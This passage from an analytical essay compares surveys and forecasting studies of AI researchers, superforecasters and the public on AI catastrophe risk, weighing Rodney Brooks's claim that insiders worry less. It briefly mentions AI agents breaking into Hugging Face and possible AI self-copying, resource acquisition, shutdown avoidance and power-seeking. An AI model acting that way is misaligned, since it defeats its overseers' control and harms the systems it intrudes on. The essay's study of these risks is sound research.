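| We can always just turn off AI systems if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |

Overall, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. The statement is easy to accept because it doesn't define a catastrophe or specify how likely one is. A person could agree simply because they think engineers should consider safety. In the same survey, 43% agreed that people generally overstate catastrophic risks. If the same people answered both questions, at least 20% of them agreed with both statements.

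The answers also confirm Dafoe and Russell's point about timing. About 42% of respondents agreed that AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about, but 77% thought that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so at least 19% must have held both views. A poll with questions only about dates would have counted all of them as unconcerned.

Safety researchers were far more concerned than the other respondents in Field's survey, but there were very few of them. Field's percentages are consistent with 86 people having stated their occupation, of whom eight were safety researchers and 14 worked in industry. The averages for the safety researchers are all exact sevenths, so they probably come from only seven people. Most of the safety researchers had taken part in the Cambridge fellowship programme that funded Field's study. People usually choose such work because they think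 the danger is serious, so their concern is not surprising.

The comparison between academia and industry is more directly relevant to Brooks's view that experience with real products makes people less fearful. Industry respondents were slightly more inclined than academics to think that people overstate the risks, and slightly less inclined to think that researchers should be concerned. Both differences are in the direction he would expect, but only 14 respondents were from industry, so either could easily be due to chance. Industry respondents were also a little less likely to call AGI too distant to worry about.

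The most worried group in the table also had the highest opinion of what existing methods could achieve. This fits Brooks's wider argument, and one would expect it if fear rests partly on an estimate of AI's abilities. But the survey doesn't establish whose estimate is right. The safety researchers may overrate current methods, or the others may underrate them, as forecasters of benchmark scores have mostly done since 2021.

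Field favours another explanation for the disagreement, which is that many sceptics have never encountered the arguments. He asked respondents how well they knew several terms from safety research, including instrumental convergence, one of the premises of Bostrom's argument. His results show that 21% knew it well or fairly well, 16% knew a little about it, and 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. His abstract, however, gives the impression that only 21% had heard of it.

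People who knew the term better were less likely to think that the risks are overstated, but the correlation was -0.23, so familiarity accounted for only about 5% of the variation in their answers. Knowledge of particular ideas made a larger difference to particular beliefs. Among respondents who knew about scalable oversight, which covers ways to supervise systems more capable than the people checking them, 15% agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the others.

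These figures don't show whether reading about safety makes people worried or worry leads them to read about it. Field's experiment gives some reason to doubt that unfamiliarity explains much. He randomly assigned respondents to read one of four passages, including an excerpt from Russell's *Of Myths and Moonshine* and a news article that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk, and then asked for their opinions again. Agreement shifted slightly towards concern, but not enough to show that the passages had any effect. The test is weak, though, because a few minutes' reading can hardly replace years of familiarity with a subject.

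The most concerned respondents, in turn, knew slightly less about some technical topics in machine learning, such as Markov random fields, which represent dependencies among many uncertain quantities. But 41% of all respondents had little or no familiarity with Markov random fields, and it isn't obvious that knowing about them helps anyone judge whether a future system could escape human control. Brooks might still take the difference as support for his view.

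### Newer surveys

O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers for *Visions, Values, Voices* (2025). Just over half thought that AI's benefits outweigh its risks. This finding is compatible with the worry reported in the AI Impacts results because, as the optimists in the 2023 survey showed, a researcher can expect AI to do more good than harm and still see a 5% or 10% chance of disaster.

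Other researchers have asked about catastrophes well short of extinction. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and can revise their answers after learning what the others think. In late 2025, 272 AI experts from around the world rated 24 kinds of risk. They thought that 18 of the 24 each had more than a 10% chance of leading to a catastrophe by 2030 if governments and companies carried on as usual.

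The experts counted either more than a million deaths or a financial loss of more than $100 billion as a catastrophe. Hurricane Katrina exceeded the financial threshold in the United States in 2005. An expert who expects a very expensive cyberattack would therefore give a high answer without fearing for humanity's survival. The result is evidence that these experts expect serious harm soon, but weak evidence of how many fear extinction.

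The newest survey covered only 103 people, all of whom had written or contributed to papers on AI. Cybernews, an online publication about computer security, ran it between 1 and 9 October 2026, and Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a report from a Romanian technology site, gives the results. Cybernews asked whether a system able to improve itself could pose a major risk to humanity within five years. About 30% found this very plausible, 33% found it somewhat plausible, and 8% did not find it plausible at all. Still, 48.5% expected AI's long-term effect on humanity to be fairly good or very good, and 29% expected it to be bad. Most respondents thought the main dangers would come from how people use AI and from its effects on society.

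Almost 40% wanted developers to slow work on the most advanced systems. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes what appears to be the same survey and reports that more than half favoured slowing or stopping such work. If it is the same survey, more than a tenth wanted the work to stop. With 103 respondents, these figures have a margin of error of about nine or ten percentage points, even if Cybernews chose its participants at random. The word "plausible" is also much weaker than "likely".

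The survey also suggests that concern about AI extends beyond people who are easily impressed by current systems. Some 22% of respondents thought that AGI already existed, by a definition that required only the level of a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks, while 52% thought that reaching it would take a fundamental breakthrough. About 64% found it at least somewhat plausible that self-improving AI would soon be a major risk, so at least some of them must also have thought that AGI needed a breakthrough.

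### Worried insiders

Open letters are another kind of evidence. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that the world should treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority on the level of pandemics and nuclear war. Many prominent AI scientists signed it. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* lists company leaders among the signatories, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Daniela Amodei of Anthropic and Lila Ibrahim of Google DeepMind. These leaders are counterexamples to Brooks's claim, taken literally.

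A letter can't show how common such views are, because it lists only the people who signed. Nobody knows how many others read it and refused, or would have signed if asked. People can also sign the same text for different reasons.

*Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that employees of leading AI companies published in July 2026, shows how much people's reasons for caution about AI can vary. Its 1,171 signatories include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and an Anthropic co-founder, Jared Kaplan. They warn of a "real risk" that AI progress will accelerate beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They ask the US government to support international work on tools that would make a deliberate slowdown possible, but they do not ask anyone to stop, and they do not mention extinction. One signatory, Laura Weidinger, reasoned that if AI will transform society as much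 as electricity did, people should introduce it with care. Somebody could support all of this while thinking that extinction is very unlikely.

The signatories also help answer a possible defense of Brooks, that conference authors are mostly academics who have never had to make a product work. The signatories work for companies whose products hundreds of millions of people use, although some of them may not be engineers or researchers.

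Some insiders have expressed much greater concern. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused both companies of gambling with humanity's future. The L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who works on AI alignment at Anthropic, agreed with him and put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10%. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave a figure of at least 10% and called it "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

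Nanda was one of twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic interviewed in a video series by Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies AI risk. Smartmania reports that Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared humanity's chances to a coin toss. Palisade acknowledges that the group is not representative. It found people through its own contacts, most of those who agreed had something they wanted to say, and safety teams were over-represented.

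Coxon said that "the people building AI" earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. This is as sweeping as Brooks's claim in the opposite direction, and the surveys do not support it either. Half of the researchers in the newest AI Impacts survey gave a probability of 10% or less, and the question set no deadline as early as 2030. The survey also included people outside the companies Coxon had in mind. Well-known researchers disagree widely. Field cites Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, who considers the chance of catastrophe effectively zero, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts it at 99%.

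Brooks has acknowledged that some of the fear comes from inside the field. In his September 2017 essay, less than two months after saying that those who give the warnings do not work in AI, he discussed the worry that highly capable machines will not share human values. He thought the worry began with researchers who saw an interesting problem and used their "well known voices" to promote it as urgent, and that others then turned it into a threat to mankind. On this account, the researchers are drawing attention to their work, and their warnings are a poor guide to the danger.

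Insiders have interests that could affect what they say in public. AI safety researchers may gain funding and influence if people take the danger seriously, and companies may benefit if their products seem powerful. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, whom Palisade Research also interviewed, advised viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI laboratory pays her. But self-interest is a much more convincing explanation for the statements of well-known people than for the high estimates that hundreds of researchers gave in the AI Impacts surveys, since filling in a questionnaire brought them no publicity.

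## AI specialists compared with forecasters and the public

Surveys of AI researchers alone cannot test Brooks's claim, which compares specialists with other people. If working in AI makes people less afraid of it, specialists should give lower estimates of the danger than outsiders who answer the same questions.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute compared experts with forecasters in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, whose participants underestimated AI's progress on benchmarks. About half of the participants were superforecasters, and the rest were experts. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues say in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) that the experts included well-published AI researchers, graduate students with a background in synthetic biology, and think-tank researchers who studied existential risk in general.

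The median AI specialist thought disaster much more likely than the median superforecaster did:

| What AI causes by 2100 | AI specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| A catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years | 12% | 2.13% |
| Human extinction | 3% | 0.38% |

The specialists' estimate for extinction was about eight times the superforecasters', the opposite of what we would expect from Brooks's claim. But the organisers recruited volunteers, partly through effective altruism, a movement in which worry about AI is common, so the specialists were not a random sample of people who work in AI. According to the tournament's report, 42% of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. One participant, Peter McCluskey, wrote afterwards that he had not noticed anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning.

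The experts also gave higher estimates than the superforecasters for other causes of extinction, including nuclear weapons and engineered diseases, but the gap was widest for AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* notes that people who thought one of these risks was high tended to think the others were high too. Part of the gap on AI may therefore come from a general readiness to expect disaster, or from the superforecasters' habit of giving unprecedented events very low probabilities, and have little to do with what either group knew about AI.

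Participants could earn money for persuasive arguments as well as for accurate forecasts. They argued for four months, but neither side changed the other's views much. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their beliefs, and do so more freely when a forecast is too distant for the result to embarrass them. They found that the strongest believers in AI risk made particularly extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future, and also overestimated how worried other people were.

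*Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports that participants agreed much more about near-term AI than about its dangers. AI specialists expected some achievements a little sooner than superforecasters did. Their median date for an AI system to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad was 2030, compared with 2035 for the superforecasters, and both proved too late. If the most worried people were afraid because they had an inflated view of present AI, we would expect their forecasts for the next few years to be extreme as well.

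Karger and colleagues' explanation could also apply to the superforecasters. Nobody can check an estimate of 0.38% any time soon either, so a person could keep a very low estimate as comfortably as a very high one.

### Eight weeks of argument

Some readers of the tournament's results suspected that the superforecasters had never properly considered the arguments for AI risk. Others suspected that the experts had spent too much time with people who agreed with them. Rosenberg and colleagues tested these explanations in April and May 2023 by bringing together 22 people who disagreed strongly.

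The 11 sceptics, nine superforecasters and two domain experts, had all put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew a lot about AI, and the researchers expected each of them to give a figure above 10%. Many came recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that funded the study. Because the researchers chose people for their opinions, the gap between the groups does not show how far specialists and superforecasters differ in general. The study is more useful for finding out what such people disagree about.

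All the participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The researchers defined this as extinction, or a collapse that keeps the world's population below one million or its economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. Participants read, debated online and held video calls in which each had to summarise the other's view. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them cited a reason unrelated to the sceptics' arguments, which was that governments and the public had begun to take the danger seriously.

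By the end, each side could describe the other's best arguments about as well as the other side could, so failure to understand the case for worry probably wasn't the only reason the sceptics were unworried. The strict definition of catastrophe doesn't explain much of the gap either. When the researchers asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the medians were 1% and 32%.

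#### Questions that would change their minds

The participants also looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change people's estimates. They and the researchers came up with about 250 ideas and made quick forecasts on 33. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics would worry more after such a finding, and the concerned group would worry less if years passed without one.

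Even so, the researchers calculated that the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. No crux could have moved the sceptics far on average, because a person's current estimate must equal the average of the estimates they expect to hold later. Someone who now says 0.1% can expect at most a 10% chance of ever moving to 1%, since 10% of 1% is already 0.1%.

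The two groups mostly wanted to know different things. The concerned participants cared most about progress in alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. The sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments, so they cared most about new lethal technologies and real cases of AI seeking power in harmful ways. AI's near-term economic effects were weak cruxes, as were many milestones in its abilities.

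This is evidence that concern does not rest mainly on overestimating present AI. If it did, learning what AI could do by 2030 should have greatly changed the concerned group's estimates. A more direct test would ask both groups what current systems can do and check their answers.

Questioning the same people again now would also be useful, because AI agents have since broken into Hugging Face. That falls short of copying themselves and evading shutdown, but it is a real case of harmful behaviour, the kind of evidence the sceptics said theory could not replace.

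#### Agreement about capability, disagreement about what follows

The two groups gave powerful AI almost the same chance of arriving by 2100. The median sceptic put it at 90% and the median concerned participant at 88%. Rosenberg and colleagues defined powerful AI as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. The sceptics therefore expected AI to move beyond narrow tasks, so doubts about inferring general intelligence from narrow performance would not explain why they were less afraid.

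The two groups disagreed about what would happen afterwards. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force determining the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Some sceptics thought that AI would also need strong physical abilities to do severe harm, and that many uncommon tasks would still require people. Brooks makes similar points about robots and factory wiring. The groups also differed over how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone and how well society would respond.

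The gap was much smaller for the next thousand years. The median sceptic gave a 30% chance, and the median concerned participant 40%, that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make human life very unhappy in that time. Many sceptics were still worried by their lower figures for this century, and one wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

The dates are harder to interpret than the probabilities. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* asked whether AI would count as having displaced humans if people chose to follow the advice of AI systems that served their interests. Participants who answered this differently would give different dates even if they expected the same future. Still, a gap of 405 years is probably too large for wording alone to explain.

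Rosenberg and colleagues also traced the disagreement to beliefs that had little to do with AI. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned participants started from the fact that many large animals died out after humans arrived, and thought people would be in a similar position once AI was much more capable than they were. An engineer's knowledge of how AI systems fail does not settle which starting point is better.

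### The current panel

The institute's standing panel now puts questions about risk to experts, superforecasters and members of the public. It defined a major harm event as one in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The first row of this table comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a survey carried out in May and June, and the others from one that the Forecasting Research Institute had begun in April:

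| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median chance of a major harm event by 2050 | 62% | 70% | 35% |
| Share expecting AI to have a positive effect on the US over 20 years | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |
| Share expecting people to get better at solving problems | 72.7% | 69.8% | 48.6% |
| Share expecting people to get worse at forming meaningful relationships | 68.4% | 50.9% | 66.7% |

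In 2022, superforecasters were far less worried about extinction than AI specialists were, but in 2026 they gave a major harm event a higher probability than the experts did. They were also the most hopeful about AI's overall effect on the country. Like the optimists in the surveys of AI researchers, they could be hopeful about the overall effect and still expect serious harm.

The public was the least hopeful group, yet it gave the lowest chance of a major harm event. The forecasters most often expected such an event to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduced into critical infrastructure. People who seldom think about power grids or hospital software may not have considered these possibilities. Neither requires general intelligence, so giving a high chance of a major harm event doesn't imply a high opinion of AI's competence.

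The panel's "experts" are also a broader group than the people Brooks had in mind. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) lists 277 experts: 63 computer scientists, 57 people in industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks. If the later surveys had a similar mix, more than half of their experts were economists or policy researchers, who did not work in AI in Brooks's sense.

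For catastrophes that kill more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the institute asked about two possible worlds. In one, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. In the other, it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The median expert gave these chances of a catastrophe caused by AI:

| Progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
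| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Faster progress makes the risk five times as high by 2050 or 2100, and more than twelve times as high by 2030. Brooks's doubts about rapid progress are therefore relevant to the size of the risk, as they were in the conditional argument. Someone who accepts the figures for 2100, considers only these two worlds, and thinks rapid progress is 50% likely should put the risk at 6%. If Brooks convinces them that rapid progress is only 10% likely, their estimate should fall to 2.8%.

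But it would not fall below 2% even if he convinced them that rapid progress was impossible. A fivefold difference also could not explain the disagreement between the two groups that Rosenberg and colleagues studied, whose final estimates differed by a factor of more than 160. That study used a stricter definition of catastrophe, so the comparison is only rough.

The median expert also thought that a catastrophe from any cause was 15% likely by 2100 if progress was rapid. The institute calculated the share of the total risk that each expert attributed to AI, and the median share was about two thirds if progress was rapid and 30% if it was slow.

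### AI experts and the American public

Many people outside the field are uneasy about AI, and on some questions they are much more negative than specialists. The Pew Research Center's *How the US Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares 5,410 US adults, surveyed in August 2024, with AI experts, of whom there were 1,013 according to the technology news site eWeek. Pew had recruited the adults by choosing home addresses at random, so they represent the country better than website volunteers would.

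Pew asked what effect AI would have on the United States over the next 20 years. Among experts, 56% expected it to be very or somewhat positive, compared with 17% of the public. It also asked how people felt about the increased use of AI in daily life:

| Feeling about more AI in daily life | AI experts | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| More excited than concerned | 47% | 11% |
| More concerned than excited | 15% | 51% |
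| Neither of these | 38% | 38% |

Brooks would predict this pattern, with outsiders more concerned than insiders. But Pew asked about daily life, and people can be concerned about AI there without fearing that it will get out of control. In three experiments with 10,800 participants, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) found that people were much more concerned about immediate harms than about existential ones. So most of the public's unease is probably not the fear that Brooks set out to explain.

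The gap was even wider on a question about personal benefit. *AI experts are optimistic, but Americans are wary, Pew survey shows* (2025) reports that about three quarters of the experts expected AI to benefit them. The experts and the public could both be right, since AI provides the experts with their careers and may threaten other people's. The gap on this question may therefore reflect different interests rather than different knowledge.

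The two groups agreed on some points. Both wanted more personal control over AI, and both worried that regulation would not go far enough.

The share of the public that expects a positive effect also varies greatly between surveys, from 17% in Pew's survey to 42% on the institute's panel less than two years later. The experts' figures were almost the same, at 56% and 57.5%. Public opinion may have changed, or people willing to answer long forecasting surveys may be unusually interested in AI. The two organisations may also have offered different answer options.

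Estimates of extinction risk are even less stable among people who have little practice with small probabilities. In research connected with the 2022 tournament, the public's median estimate of existential risk was 5% with one phrasing of the question and 1 in 15 million with another. Whether the public appears to fear extinction more or less than specialists do would therefore depend mainly on how researchers phrased the question.

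### What a gap would prove

If a well-designed survey found that AI specialists feared extinction less than everyone else, Brooks could say that they know better because they have seen failures that never appear in a demonstration. If outsiders see only the demonstration and so overestimate the system, it is reasonable to trust the specialists more about what it can do and how soon it will be useful.

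But an estimate of existential risk also depends on how hard it would be to kill everyone and how governments would react to early warnings. A biologist or a political scientist may know more about these questions than someone who trains neural networks. Participants in the study by Rosenberg and colleagues disagreed about such questions. AI specialists may know more about whether AI systems will develop dangerous goals, but experience with present systems is limited evidence about far more capable ones.

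Superforecasters are instead experts at weighing evidence and avoiding overconfidence, and they have been scored on it many times. But their record comes from short-term questions, which in one large project stayed open for an average of 214 days. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) explains that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to extreme risks because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and it is hard to find near-term events that stand in for the long-run outcome. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found no correlation between people's accuracy on short-run questions and their beliefs about existential risk, so short-run accuracy gives no reason to prefer either the worried or the unworried.

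#### Who chooses to work in AI

Specialists might also have been less afraid before they learned anything about AI, since few people want to build something they think will end in disaster. Suppose half of 1,000 students are worried about AI, and 100 of the unworried and 50 of the worried go into AI research. One third of the new researchers are then worried, compared with about 53% of the students who chose other careers (450 of 850). A survey would show that the researchers were less worried than outsiders, even though they had not yet learned anything about AI.

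People who become worried later may leave, as Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, and surveys of the field then no longer count them. Those who stay have salaries and often shares that depend on AI's success. Anonymous surveys remove the reward for saying that AI is safe, but respondents may still have come to believe it because it suits them.

Safety research, by contrast, attracts people who are worried about AI, and they work mainly with others who share their concern. A high average risk estimate among them is therefore no better as evidence than a low average among product engineers. The same problem affects the specialists in the 2022 tournament, because many had links to effective altruism.

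It is unclear whether financial interests lead people at AI companies to overstate or understate the danger. *Big bang, low bar*, an essay on how to assess risks in public, criticises a *Nature* editorial for claiming that the image of AI as an all-powerful machine helps technology firms by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulation. The essay objects that the editorial dismissed the concerns of leading scientists without comparable expertise on the other side. If the editorial's claim is right, employees have a reason to exaggerate the danger as well as a reason to play it down, and a critic can cite one motive or the other to dismiss any estimate they dislike.

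#### Separating knowledge from selection

A researcher could separate these effects by questioning students before they specialise and again some years later, including those who had left the field. The results might look like this:

| Share worried about existential risk | Before specialising | Five years later |
|---|---|---|
| Students who went into AI | 30% | 24% |
| Students who went into other fields | 40% | 38% |

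The gap in worry was 14 percentage points at the end, but 10 of those points were there at the start. Worry fell by 6 points among those who went into AI and by 2 among the others, so at most 4 points of the gap could come from what people learned in the field. Someone who saw only an ordinary survey taken at the end might credit the whole gap to expertise.

Those 4 points could also come from salaries or from colleagues' opinions. To isolate the effect of knowledge, a researcher could offer a long course on how AI systems work and fail, with no job attached, and choose among the applicants by lottery, so that the winners and losers would start with similar beliefs on average. A second lottery could assign some people to an equally long course on the arguments for AI risk, because ignorance might make people too calm as well as too fearful. Field's experiment also assigned reading at random,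 but only a few minutes of it.

The researcher would also need to ask everyone for forecasts that can be checked within a year or two. If the course on AI systems made people less worried and more accurate about what those systems could do next, that would support Brooks's explanation. If it made them more accurate but no less worried, their worry would have to come from something other than misjudging the machines.
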